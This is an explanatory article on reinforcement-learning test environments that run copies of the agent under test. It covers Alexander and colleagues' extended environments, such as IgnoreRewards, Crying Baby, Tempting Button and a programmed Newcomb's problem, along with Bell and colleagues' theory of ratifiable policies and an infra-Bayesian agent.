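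With the pool, the true coin-flipper and its copy always flip the same way, so the agent gets the +1 it should get for ignoring rewards. Its flips still vary between runs because each run uses a new pool, so an experimenter can repeat the test and average the results.

The pool has to be read-only. If instances removed numbers as they used them, each action by the copy would use up a number meant for the true agent, and the simulation would change the true agent's behaviour. An agent that stores what it has learned in a file on disk can have a more serious form of the same fault, which can't be fixed by changing how random numbers are supplied.

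Suppose all instances of the small learner kept their two values in one shared file. On turn 1, the agent and its copy both take action 0, and the agent gets +1. The environment trains the copy first, and the copy writes 0 into the file as the value of action 0. The agent then trains on its real reward and overwrites the 0 with a 1. On turn 2, both read the same file, so both take action 0 again. This repeats on every turn, and the agent always gets +1. The −1 rewards on turns 2 and 4 of the original trace no longer occur, because the copy now acts on the rewards that the environment is designed to hide from it.

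In this example the copy went wrong, but the true agent could just as easily read values that the copy had written. Alexander and colleagues say nobody should use their technique on agents that can inadvertently influence other copies of themselves in this way.

Standard agents do not meet the condition by default. Alexander and colleagues tested three widely used neural-network learners from Stable Baselines3 (DQN, A2C and PPO) and had to modify them to make them semi-deterministic and able to run in extended environments. Their library, ExtendedEnvironments, includes the modified agents and is on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. The same few methods are enough to program a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the player to do. They are also enough to attach IgnoreRewards to an existing game such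 as CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart.

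## The questions such an environment can put to an agent

IgnoreRewards changes the rewards in the agent's past, computes the action a copy of the agent would take with that altered past, and rewards the true agent for taking the same action. Alexander and colleagues describe other environments in the library that make the same comparison after shortening or lengthening the past or, in one case, altering the agent itself. They also describe environments that test the agent on its own behaviour, measure how its program runs, or use the copy to play another character.

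### A different past

The LimitedMemory environment rewards the agent for acting as it would if only the last n turns had ever happened. It compares the agent's action with that of a fresh copy trained on just those turns. If n is 2, the agent's action on the tenth turn should match π(x₈y₈x₉y₉x₁₀).

An agent matches every time if its choices never depend on anything older than n turns, so the test can show whether older experience still affects its choices. The test is hard for an agent that has learned a great deal, because after a thousand turns it may have settled on action 1 while a copy with five turns of experience is still trying things out. The shortened history is also often one the agent could not have produced, because it begins with choices that only an experienced agent would make.

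FalseMemories rewards the agent for acting as it would if some invented turns had come before the real ones. The environment can train a copy of the agent on the invented turns before the run starts and on the real turns as they happen, so it only has to run one copy.

The small learner from the IgnoreRewards example starts with both actions valued at 0.5 and replaces an action's value with the latest reward for it. If the invented past is a single turn in which action 0 earned −1, the copy starts with values of −1 and 0.5 and takes action 1. The true agent takes action 0 and gets −1 for the mismatch. It now has the same values as the copy, and the two agree on every later turn. The learner reaches this agreement without learning anything about the invented past, because the penalty for the mismatch happens to equal the reward in that past.

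Alexander and colleagues say that both environments give the agent an incentive "to remember incorrectly". To do this on purpose, an agent would have to work out what it would have done if its past had been different.

### A different agent

An agent's learning rate determines how far one reward moves its estimates. With a learning rate of 0.4, an estimate moves 40% of the way from its old value to the new reward. The environment IncentivizeLearningRate runs a copy of the agent with half the learning rate on the same history. The agent gets +1 if its action matches the copy's and −1 if it doesn't.

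Suppose the agent and the copy both value action 0 at 1 and action 1 at 0.5, and action 0 then earns −1. The agent, with a learning rate of 0.4, lowers its estimate for action 0 to 0.2 and switches to action 1. The copy, with a learning rate of 0.2, lowers its estimate only to 0.6 and stays with action 0. The environment then penalizes the agent for switching.

Alexander and colleagues describe this as an incentive for an agent to act as if its learning rate were half its true value. They suggest that extended environments could lead agents to learn about their own internal mechanisms. But learning more slowly isn't enough to pass the test. Suppose a programmer rewrites the agent so that it halves its learning-rate setting before using it. The environment still halves the copy's setting, so the rewritten agent learns at 0.2 and its copy at 0.1. To match the copy on every turn, an agent has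 to choose actions that are the same at both settings. An agent with a learning rate of zero does this trivially, since half of zero is zero.

This test is hard to express in the formal definition, because two programs with different learning rates can have the same policy. The 2021 preprint says that the test needs the more practical, class-based framework. The 2022 version gives a formula anyway, assuming one function that reads the learning rate from an agent's program and another that changes it. That version is "intentionally vague" about what changing the learning rate means.

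### Predicting one's own action

In SelfRecognition, each observation encodes a true-or-false statement about the agent, such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1." The environment can check the statement by running an identically trained copy of the agent on observation 0. It rewards the agent for judging the statement correctly.

The agent can answer only by acting, so its answers may be part of the behaviour that the statements describe. Consider a reduced version in which action 1 means "true", action 0 means "false", and there are only two observations:

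| Observation | Statement |
|---|---|
| 0 | If this observation were 0, you would take action 1. |
| 1 | If this observation were 0, you would take action 0. |

Either answer to the first statement is correct, because the answer itself makes it so. The correct answer to the second is the opposite of the agent's answer to the first. If observation 0 stood for the second statement instead, no answer would be correct, and the agent would face a version of the liar paradox.

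An ordinary learner can pass this small quiz by trial and error, without any way of examining itself. It settles on an answer to the first statement, then learns from the rewards to give the opposite answer to the second. Trial and error would help much less in a large quiz whose statements rarely repeat. An agent that could run its own policy on a chosen observation would have a clear advantage there. Researchers can ask a language model similar questions in ordinary words.

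### Inspecting the program, and how much access each test needs

Two of the environments in the 2021 preprint by Alexander and colleagues test the agent's program without using a hypothetical situation. One is RuntimeInspector, the step-counting test mentioned earlier. Unlike a stopwatch reading, a step count doesn't depend on how fast or busy the computer is. The other, DeterminismInspector, repeats a call to the agent's action function and rewards the agent if the action is the same.

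The earlier agent that picks at random on 20% of turns gives the same action on two calls with probability 0.82, so it would pass ten such checks in a row about 14% of the time. An agent that flips a coin using the shared pool of random numbers passes every time, because the test can't detect variation between runs.

The tests differ in how much access to the agent they need:

| Test | What the environment does | What it rewards | Access needed |
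|---|---|---|---|
| LimitedMemory | Trains a fresh copy on the last n turns | Matching the copy | Run and reset a copy |
| FalseMemories | Trains a copy on invented turns, then real ones | Matching the copy | Run and reset a copy |
| SelfRecognition | Runs a copy on the observation in the statement | A correct judgement | Run and reset a copy |
| DeterminismInspector | Repeats a call to the action function | The same action again | Run the agent or a copy |
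| IncentivizeLearningRate | Runs a copy with half the learning rate | Matching the copy | Change a setting inside the copy |
| RuntimeInspector | Counts steps with a debugger | Taking few steps | Watch the program execute |

An experimenter could run the first four tests without reading the agent's code. The learning-rate test requires an agent with a learning rate, which many simple agents lack. The step count depends on how the programmer wrote the agent. Python's debugger follows only Python code, so a neural network that does its arithmetic in a compiled library may register few steps even when it does a lot of computation.

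### The Crying Baby

In the memory and learning-rate tests, the copy shows what the agent would do under altered conditions. The environment can also give the copy a part of its own. In Crying Baby, the true agent plays a parent who decides each turn whether to feed a baby, and a copy of the agent plays the baby, which laughs or cries. This is a condensed version of the code with some names changed:

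```python
FEED, DONT_FEED = 0, 1                # the parent's actions
LAUGH, CRY = 0, 1                     # the baby's actions

class CryingBaby:
    def __init__(self, AgentClass):
        self.baby = AgentClass()      # the copy plays the baby
        self.food = 5
        self.last_seen = FEED

    def start(self):
        return LAUGH                  # the parent first sees laughter

    def step(self, action):
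        if action == FEED:
            self.food = min(self.food + 1, 9)
        else:
            self.food = max(self.food - 1, 0)
        baby_action = self.baby.act(action)
        parent_reward = 1 if baby_action == LAUGH else -1
        baby_reward = 1 if 2 < self.food < 8 else -1
        self.baby.train(self.last_seen, baby_action,
                        baby_reward, action)
        self.last_seen = action
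        return parent_reward, baby_action
```

The parent sees what the baby does and gets +1 for laughter and −1 for crying. The baby sees whether the parent fed it and gets +1 if its food level is between 3 and 7. Only the parent's rewards count towards the agent's score, and the baby's rewards matter only because the copy trains on them.

If the small learner plays both parts, the run goes like this:

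| Turn | Parent | Food | Baby | Parent's reward | Baby's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | feeds | 6 | laughs | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | feeds | 7 | laughs | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | feeds | 8 | laughs | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | feeds | 9 | cries | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | doesn't feed | 8 | laughs | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | doesn't feed | 7 | laughs | +1 | +1 |
| 11 | doesn't feed | 2 | laughs | +1 | −1 |
| 13 | doesn't feed | 0 | laughs | +1 | −1 |

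The baby cries once, when it is overfed, and the parent then stops feeding it for good. The baby is hungry from turn 11 but keeps laughing, because laughing and crying each earned it −1 the last time it tried them, and this learner breaks ties in favour of action 0 (laughing). The parent therefore earns +1 on every turn but one, even though the baby is starving.

A more capable agent would also be more capable as the baby and might discover that crying brings food, which would make the parent's task harder. Two agents therefore face different babies, and one may score higher only because its baby was easier to look after.

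The published code also seems to contain a mistake. When it trains the baby, it pairs the baby's latest action with the parent's previous move, not the current one the baby was responding to. This doesn't affect the small learner, which ignores observations, but it could cause an agent that learns a separate response to each observation to learn the wrong ones.

Alexander and colleagues call the example a gross oversimplification of parents and children. They also warn against picturing the two players as identical twins, because the same decision-making program can control two different bodies with different experiences. The environment could add decades of turns before the baby arrives, so that the parent has a lifetime of experience and the baby has none.

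They also speculate about how self-reflection might have evolved. Living things often deal with relatives, whose behaviour follows roughly the same inherited rules as their own. An organism could therefore predict what a relative will do partly by considering what it would do itself in the same position. The paper offers no evidence for this beyond the analogy.

In another of the library's environments, the agent plays against its copy. The game is adversarial sequence prediction, from a 2008 paper by Bill Hibbard. One player tries to predict the other's next symbol, and the other tries to be unpredictable. One side can consistently beat an identical opponent. If the small learner plays both sides with two symbols, and each side gets +1 for winning a turn and −1 for losing it, the predictor wins turns 1 and 3, loses turns 2 and 4, and wins every turn from turn 5 on. The other player's values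 for the two symbols are then both −1, so it keeps choosing symbol 0, and the predictor keeps guessing 0.

### Why simple tests leave out other agents

Putting copies of the agent in other roles is meant to solve a problem with measures of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure favors simple environments, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. An environment with a capable opponent must contain the opponent's program. If that adds a kilobyte, the weight falls by a factor of about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The score would then barely depend on how the agent deals with other capable agents.

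*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) notes that some extremely complex environments could contain intelligent beings, but that the chance of generating one at random is almost zero. It concludes that test designers must insert other agents deliberately. *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) proposes environments with several roles, with randomly generated agents in all but one.

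Alexander, in *Extended subdomains* (2022), replies that this only moves the problem. If the random agents are arbitrary programs, almost none of them will be intelligent. A generator that produced intelligent agents reasonably often would be almost as hard to build as artificial general intelligence.

He also argues that the problem affects any benchmark that consists of simple tests or draws them from a simple generator. The opponents in Atari games, for example, are simple automatons, and a truly intelligent opponent would be far more complex than the game around it. Similarly, in image classification, one could test how well a classifier learns to predict the labels that another, highly capable classifier would give. This resembles the social skill of anticipating a colleague, but the test would have to include the other classifier.

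Alexander's solution is to have the test run the agent being tested as the other player. Calling the agent takes only a short piece of code, however long the agent's own program is. Developers have long trained programs by self-play, in games from backgammon to StarCraft II. Alexander uses self-play to measure an agent's general ability across many environments.

He states the result as a theorem. Let F be a program that takes an agent and builds a test around it, such as a game of Super Breakout with that agent as the player's partner. Let L(a, t, n) be agent a's performance on test t at step n, and let L′ be the same measure for tests that can run the agent. Then there is a single test F\*, about as complex as F, such that for every agent a and every n:

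L′(a, F\*, n) = L(a, F(a), n)

In the proof, F\* applies F to whichever agent is under test and then behaves as the resulting test would. The theorem requires that scores depend only on what the programs compute, not on how they are written.

Alexander presents this as at least a partial solution. Its main limit is that each agent meets only itself. With 100 agents, F produces 100 different tests, and pairing every agent with every test gives 10,000 results. F\* reproduces only the 100 results in which the agent's partner is itself. These can't show how an agent would deal with a partner unlike itself, which is a large part of what people usually mean by social intelligence. A weak agent also gets a weak partner, so only capable agents are tested with capable partners.

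Alexander thinks it is fairer to test an agent against copies of itself than against a fixed opponent, since an opponent built from a large neural network would bias the test towards agents of that kind. He compares this bias to judging a Martian by how well it can raise a human baby, or a human by how well they can raise a Martian one. He argues that it would be fairer to judge each by how well it raises a baby of its own species. This seems a good reason to use copies when comparing very different kinds of agent, but a weaker one when predicting how an agent will behave among agents unlike itself.

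He also considers the objection that there is nothing social about playing with one's own clone. He answers that a clone needn't share the agent's memories, and that different training can give it a different personality. A test could make the agent play chess against a clone trained on 50 years of random stimuli. His example is a game of paper-rock-scissors in which the clone trains twice on every turn and the agent once. The environment takes roughly 10 or 20 lines of code.

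How much training the clone twice on each reward changes it depends on the agent. It makes no difference to the small learner, because replacing a value with the same reward twice has the same effect as doing it once. If an agent moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each reward, training twice moves it 19% of the way, so the clone behaves much like a copy of the agent with nearly double the learning rate. That may not count as a different personality, but a programmer could give the clone much more unusual training.

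The method doesn't extend easily to people. Testing a person would require predicting what they would do in arbitrary situations. Alexander notes that even a perfect genetic clone wouldn't be enough, since a person's actions also depend on a lifetime of learning.

### Pseudo-visibility in computer games

The difficulty of simulating people matters less if the environment only trains the computer-controlled characters in a game that people will play later. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022) proposes a new kind of game mechanic based on this kind of training. A pseudo-visible player is in plain sight, but the characters have learned to act as if the player weren't there, unless they have a strong enough reason to react.

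The training environment draws the world first and then the player, so it also has a picture of each scene without the player. When the player is pseudo-visible, the environment finds the action the character would take if it saw the picture without the player. If the character actually takes a different action, the environment subtracts a penalty, q, from the character's reward. The finished game needs only the trained character and doesn't have to simulate anyone.

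Suppose a guard loses 50 points if the player steals a treasure, and q is 2. If reacting always prevents the theft and carries no other penalty, the guard does better by reacting when the chance of theft is above 4%. With q at 20, the threshold is 40%, so the player can get much closer before the guard reacts. Pseudo-visibility therefore becomes more like real invisibility as the penalty grows.

Alexander and Pedersen describe ways characters could avoid the penalty. A street racer could swerve all over the road whether or not the player is near. It could then cut the player off without a penalty, because it would have swerved anyway. In a group of soldiers, one could accept the penalty and point at the player, and the others could then open fire. The others avoid the penalty if they would also have fired at empty ground where their comrade was pointing, because the environment removes the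 player but not the pointing soldier.

Even with q set to 0, the extra query can change a character's training if the query uses up a random number, as with the copies discussed earlier. Alexander and Pedersen suggest a similar remedy, which is to give each policy its own random number generator that advances only when that policy trains.

They suspect that current agents would struggle to discover the reason for the penalty, since as far as they know none are designed to consider what they would do if the player were invisible. So they describe a wrapper that does this for the agent. Whenever the wrapper detects a pseudo-visible player, it erases the player from the picture, runs the agent on the result, and adds the resulting action to what the agent sees. The agent then only has to learn that departing from the suggested action brings a penalty of q. Although the agent is running itself,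 it can't loop forever, because the erased picture contains no pseudo-visible player and so the wrapper doesn't run the agent a second time on it.

The environment could add the same suggestions to its observations, and Alexander and Pedersen say that this might be easier to implement with current technology. They prefer the wrapper because they regard the lack of self-reflection as a shortcoming of the agent. They argue informally that the wrapper would help, since an agent that can learn to follow random suggestions should find it no harder to follow suggestions from its own policy. They don't report any experiments with the wrapper or with a game that uses it.

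## Environments that reward or punish a predicted choice

Most of the tests so far compare two actions and reward the agent when they match. The library of Alexander and colleagues also includes Tempting Button, where the predicted action itself brings a reward or a punishment. On turns with no button, the agent loses points if it would have pushed one.

### A free reward that costs more than it pays

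Each turn puts the agent in a room, and a random 25% of rooms contain a button. If the room has a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. If it doesn't, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs the copy as if the room had a button, as in the oracular obstacle course, and gives the agent −1 if the copy pushes the button and +1 if it does anything else.

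Suppose an agent pushes with probability p whenever it sees a button. In rooms with a button it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and in rooms without one it earns the opposite, 1 − 2p. Its average over all rooms is therefore:

0.25(2p − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p

An agent that always pushes gets −0.5 per turn, one that flips a coin gets 0, and one that never pushes gets +0.5.

Alexander and colleagues conclude that the agent does best by committing itself to never pushing a button, even though an agent standing in front of one has good reason to push it. Any single push leaves the later rooms and the rewards in them unchanged.

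In 2021 they ran four standard learners on this environment for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. DQN is a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table, while A2C and PPO adjust their action probabilities directly.

| Agent | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

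The values of p in the last column are calculated from the expression 0.5 − p, so each is an average over the whole run. All four did worse than an agent flipping a coin.

The Q-learner's score is close to what its settings allow. Alexander and colleagues list its ε as 0.9. That symbol usually means the chance of exploring, but the score fits only if 0.9 is the chance of taking the action that looks best. With two actions, such an agent would push 90% of the time because pushing looks best and another 5% through random exploration, for an average of −0.45.

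PPO's score is harder to interpret. PPO could have settled at a pushing rate of about 74%, or started near 50% and still been climbing when the run ended. These are old results for one configuration of each algorithm, and they matter mainly because they have a general explanation.

### Where the learner loses track of the cost

A Q-learner that sees a button gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. The next room is random either way, so under any fixed policy the later rewards are the same on average. Pushing is therefore worth 2 more than not pushing.

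This holds even for the policy of never pushing. If an agent with that policy pushed the button once as an experiment, it would find that pushing gave a reward 2 higher than not pushing.

If the true agent pushes a real button with probability p and the copy pushes a hypothetical one with probability q, the average reward per turn is 0.25(2p − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2q). Raising p by 0.1 adds 0.05, and raising q by 0.1 subtracts 0.15. The agent can't change one without the other, so raising both by 0.1 lowers its average reward by 0.1 per turn.

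But a learner that credits each action with the rewards that follow it picks up only the gain of 0.05. The loss of 0.15 occurs in the empty rooms, where the agent's actions have no effect, so the learner just associates those rooms with low reward.

### Ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of this kind of failure. Its motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers can't tell which style it has chosen that day, careful driving will probably look better, because the car has fewer accidents and loses only a little time. But once a careful model is common on the roads, other drivers learn that it always gives way, and they cut in front of it. Its travel times then depend on its policy, which other drivers know, as well as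 on what it does at a particular junction.

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and two rules that give the probabilities of the next state and the reward from the current state and action. A Newcomblike decision process adds the agent's policy, π, which gives a probability for each action in each state, as an input to both rules. The rules also cover actions that the policy never takes, so it makes sense to ask what an agent would earn by departing from its policy for one turn.

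Tempting Button fits this model with two states, a room with a button and a room without one. The reward in the room without a button depends on the probability that the policy π assigns to pushing the button in the other room.

Bell and colleagues write q_π(a | s) for the expected discounted future reward when the agent takes action a in state s and otherwise follows policy π. They define a policy as strongly ratifiable if, in each state, every action it might take has the highest q_π value. The agent then has no reason to prefer a different action, given how the environment responds to its current policy.

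The term comes from ratificationism, a philosophical doctrine that separates a decision from the act it leads to. Very roughly, a decision is rational only if its act has the highest expected utility, given that one has made that decision. In a Newcomblike process, the policy corresponds to the decision, and the action sampled from it corresponds to the act.

Their central theorem concerns agents that maintain estimates of q_π and use them to choose actions. It has two conditions:

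- The agent becomes greedy, meaning that the probability of its taking an action with a nearly maximal estimate approaches 1.
- If the agent's policy settles down, its estimates approach the true values for that policy.

If such an agent's policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. Otherwise, the limit policy would keep using an action that was worse than another, accurate estimates would eventually show this, and the agent would move away from the policy.

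Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA satisfy the condition on estimates under fairly mild assumptions. The agent must keep exploring and use suitable learning rates, and small changes in its policy must cause only small changes in the environment's behaviour.

In Tempting Button, pushing is worth 2 more than not pushing under every policy, so a ratifiable policy must always push, but the best policy never pushes. A learner that meets the theorem's conditions therefore can't converge to the best policy. The 2021 Q-learner doesn't exactly meet those conditions, because it kept exploring at a constant rate, but it behaved as the theorem would lead us to expect.

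The theorem doesn't cover policy-gradient methods such as A2C and PPO, which Bell and colleagues leave for later work. The arithmetic with p and q suggests that these methods should have the same problem. They make an action more likely when higher rewards follow it, which again counts the gain from p but not the loss from q. A2C's average of −0.498 is consistent with this.

### Good scores through lack of curiosity

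The theorem depends on exploration. Without it, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the limit is weakly ratifiable, which means the actions the policy takes are equally good. This condition doesn't cover actions the policy never takes, so every policy that always takes the same action in a given state meets it.

An agent that doesn't explore can therefore settle on never pushing. Suppose a programmer sets a learner's initial estimate for pushing at −10, gives no credit for later turns, and has the learner always take the action with the highest estimate. It will leave every button alone, collect −1 each time, and never find out that its estimate is wrong. It will also average +0.5 per turn, the highest average available.

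Some optimal policies fail even the weaker condition. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, a₁ and a₂, where π(a₁) is the probability of taking a₁:

R(a₁, π) = 1 − 100(π(a₁) − ½)²

R(a₂, π) = −100(π(a₁) − ½)²

Both actions give more reward when the policy is close to an even mix, and a₁ always gives 1 more than a₂. The best policy takes a₁ 50.5% of the time. But this policy mixes two actions of unequal value, so a learner that estimates both values accurately will move away from it.

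### Does the agent need to examine itself?

Alexander and colleagues argue that, unless an agent introspects about what it would do at a button, "it seems the agent would have no way of realizing" why the empty rooms give the rewards they do. This is plausible for learners that assign values to individual actions, but it seems too strong as a claim about learning in general.

A learner that tries whole policies can find the best one without a model of itself or any information that the environment is running a copy of it. It pushes every button for 1,000 turns and scores about −500, then pushes none for 1,000 turns and scores about +500, so it keeps the second policy.

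Bell and colleagues mention earlier research on learners of this kind, which generally converge to the best of the policies they consider. They also mention methods that train a network to predict expected reward from a description of the policy. Such a network avoids the problem in principle, but they say it is not yet clear how practical this is. The obvious difficulty is the number of policies, since ten kinds of button already allow 1,024 ways to decide which ones to push, before counting policies that choose randomly.

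### Environments where learners never settle

Tempting Button has a ratifiable policy, and learners find it easily. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists in every Newcomblike process that responds smoothly to the learner's policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it.

One example is Death in Damascus, an old philosophical puzzle. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects the man to be. If surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and Death can predict the man's policy but not his coin flips, then always choosing the same city earns 0, while choosing with a fair coin earns 5 on average. The even mix is the only ratifiable policy, meaning the only one that is still optimal when Death expects it. An agent that usually takes the action it rates highest and rarely explores can't adopt that policy, so its own policy never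 converges.

A softmax agent has a better chance, because it gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimates. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them, and the agent usually lowers the temperature as it learns.

Bell and colleagues tested such agents on a lopsided version of the puzzle, in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the man flees with probability a, the expected reward is 10a in Damascus and 10 − 5a in Aleppo. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is both the ratifiable policy and the best one, with an average reward of about 6.7. They set the temperature at step n to n^−α, did at least 20,000 runs for each value of α, and checked the agent's estimates after 5,000 steps. The agents converged reliably as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

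Slow cooling doesn't always make an agent converge. For a three-action example called the Repellor Problem, Bell and colleagues prove that a class of learners including softmax agents almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but whenever the agent gets close to that policy, learning tends to push it away.

Their last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the agent always plays rock, so does the opponent, and every round is a draw. No policy can do better on average, because wins and losses are equally likely and a loss outweighs a win. But always playing rock isn't ratifiable, since paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability, which averages −3 per round.

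An agent would lose in this environment by settling on one move. In the experiments, agents that explored on 1% of turns kept switching between rock, paper and scissors, and they stayed with each move for longer and longer before switching. Bell and colleagues suspect that this pattern continues forever but haven't proved it.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The name "Newcomblike" comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both.

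The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so whatever the opaque box contains, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Nozick found that people divide almost evenly between the two choices, and that many on each side think the other half is being silly.

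In their first preprint, Alexander and colleagues wrote a repeated version of the problem as an extended environment. This is a condensed form of the code with some names changed:

```python
ONE_BOX, TWO_BOXES = 0, 1

class Newcomb:
    def __init__(self, AgentClass):
        self.copy = AgentClass()       # the copy serves as predictor

    def start(self):
        if self.copy.act(0) == ONE_BOX:
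            self.opaque = 1000000
        else:
            self.opaque = 0
        return 0                       # the agent always sees the same thing

    def step(self, action):
        reward = self.opaque
        if action == TWO_BOXES:
            reward = reward + 1000
        self.copy.train(0, action, reward, 0)
        self.start()                   # fill the opaque box again
        return reward, 0
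```

The copy trains on exactly what happens to the true agent, so on each turn it is in the same state as the agent it predicts. An agent that always takes one box gets 1,000,000 per turn, and one that always takes both gets 1,000.

Alexander and colleagues report that standard agents "quickly learn" to take just the opaque box, though they give no figures for this. They don't claim to have solved the original puzzle. The player in Nozick's story knows how the predictor works, and people disagree about what acting on that knowledge would mean. A reinforcement learning agent instead plays repeatedly and can only pick up patterns in its rewards.

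The standard agents learned to take one box, which seems at first to conflict with the theory of Bell and colleagues. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the agent was predicted to take one and 0 if it was predicted to take both. Taking both pays 15 or 5 in the same two cases. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both.

### Predicting the action or predicting the policy

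Because the agents are semi-deterministic, the copy makes the same random choices as the true agent and predicts each individual action correctly. Taking one box therefore always earns a reward of 1,000,000, and taking both always earns 1,000. The original puzzle is hard because someone might take one box and find it empty, or take both and find the full amount, but neither case occurs here.

For the learner, this is an ordinary choice between a large reward and a small one, and it needs only to try both actions. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can describe the problem if a predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent can't evade prediction by randomising.

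If the copy has its own random numbers, it draws an action independently from the same policy as the true agent. When that policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, regardless of the true agent's action.

| Agent's action | Copy shares the agent's random numbers | Copy draws its own |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000p on average |
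| Two boxes | 1,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000 on average |

In the right-hand column, taking two boxes always earns 1,000 more. The policy's average reward is 1,000 + 999,000p, so taking one box every time is still best, but this policy isn't ratifiable. Bell and colleagues consider this version more realistic for AI, because a program can act almost randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

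The result changes even when the copy and the agent share random numbers on only a small fraction of turns. Suppose the copy uses the agent's random numbers on a fraction c of turns and its own on the rest. Taking one box then yields 1,000,000c − 1,000 more reward on average than taking both, so it looks better once c exceeds 0.1%.

How the copy gets its random numbers therefore determines what the environment tests. If the copy and the agent share random numbers, the agent can do well just by comparing two rewards, but if their numbers are separate, the agent has to recognise that its policy affects its reward separately from its action.

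In Tempting Button, the environment runs the copy only when the real room is empty, and the agent's real action in that room doesn't affect the reward. Only the agent's action or the copy's counts on each turn, so the average reward is 0.5 − p whether or not they share random numbers. This is why the same standard agents could do well on Newcomb's problem and badly on Tempting Button, although both environments reward agents for their predicted behaviour.

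### Taking one box without settling on it

The theorem restricts the policies to which a learner can converge. It doesn't imply that learners facing the independent predictor will end up taking both boxes, because a learner that never converges may still take one box most of the time.

Suppose an agent averages all the rewards it has received for each action, and the payoffs are those used by Bell and colleagues. The agent has long favoured one box, with an average just below 10, and now tries both boxes for the first time. The predictor almost certainly predicted one box, so the agent gets 15 and begins to favour two boxes. But the predictor responds to the new policy, and the agent gets only 5 on each of the next two turns. Its average for two boxes drops to about 8.3, so it goes back to one box until it tries both again while exploring.

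If exploration is rare, this agent takes one box on nearly every turn. Bell and colleagues also prove conditions that long-run frequencies of actions must satisfy, and those conditions allow this pattern. But an agent that begins by favouring two boxes gets 0 whenever it tries one box, so it continues to favour two.

A learner's first action can matter with shared random numbers too. The small learner from the earlier examples always tries action 0 first and keeps any action that gives a reward above 0.5. In the code above, action 0 means one box, so the learner gets 1,000,000 on every turn. If a programmer swapped the two action numbers, it would take both boxes and get 1,000 on every turn.

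*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes earlier experiments with SARSA and other unmodified methods on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The learners arrived at the actions with the highest expected utility. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning maximises expected cumulative reward, which is close to expected utility in these settings. Whether a learner takes one box or two then depends on how the experimenter generates the rewards, as in the table above.

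### How the two frameworks fit together

In January 2022, Alexander and colleagues replaced the Newcomb program and the remark about standard agents with a short comparison, in which they say that their practical framework generalises Bell and colleagues' framework. A Newcomblike process can use what the agent would do if just its latest observation were different, while an extended environment can use what it would do after any history.

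Tempting Button and Newcomb's problem need only the narrower power. IgnoreRewards needs the wider power because it alters rewards from earlier turns. Reverse History also needs the wider power. Alexander and colleagues add that their formal definition would also cover Newcomblike processes if it weren't deterministic.

Bell and colleagues suggest that the environment in a Newcomblike process can estimate the agent's probabilities by sampling its actions many times. This doesn't work with a semi-deterministic agent, because a copy of it returns the same action each time unless it trains between samples. The environment would need copies with their own random numbers, which semi-determinism rules out.

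Alexander and colleagues also say that taking one box is clearly the optimal strategy once Newcomb's problem is formalised in either framework. Taking one box does earn the highest average reward, but a standard learner won't necessarily find that policy.

### An agent that compares whole policies

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that evaluates policies instead of single actions. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong.

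An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible environment and maximises its average reward. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some possibilities without probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across these possibilities is highest.

In the implementation, each possibility consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a weight λ and a constant b. If f gives the total reward for each history, the value of a policy is the lowest result, over all the possibilities, of:

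λ · E_μ[f] + b

When an observation rules out part of the future, the agent adds the expected reward from that part to b. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. The program stores only the possibilities that could be the worst for some policy, so the list stays finite.

On each turn the agent goes through a list of candidate policies, including random ones, and picks the one with the highest worst-case value. It then samples an action from that policy and passes both to the environment, so the environment doesn't have to run a copy of the agent to find out the policy.

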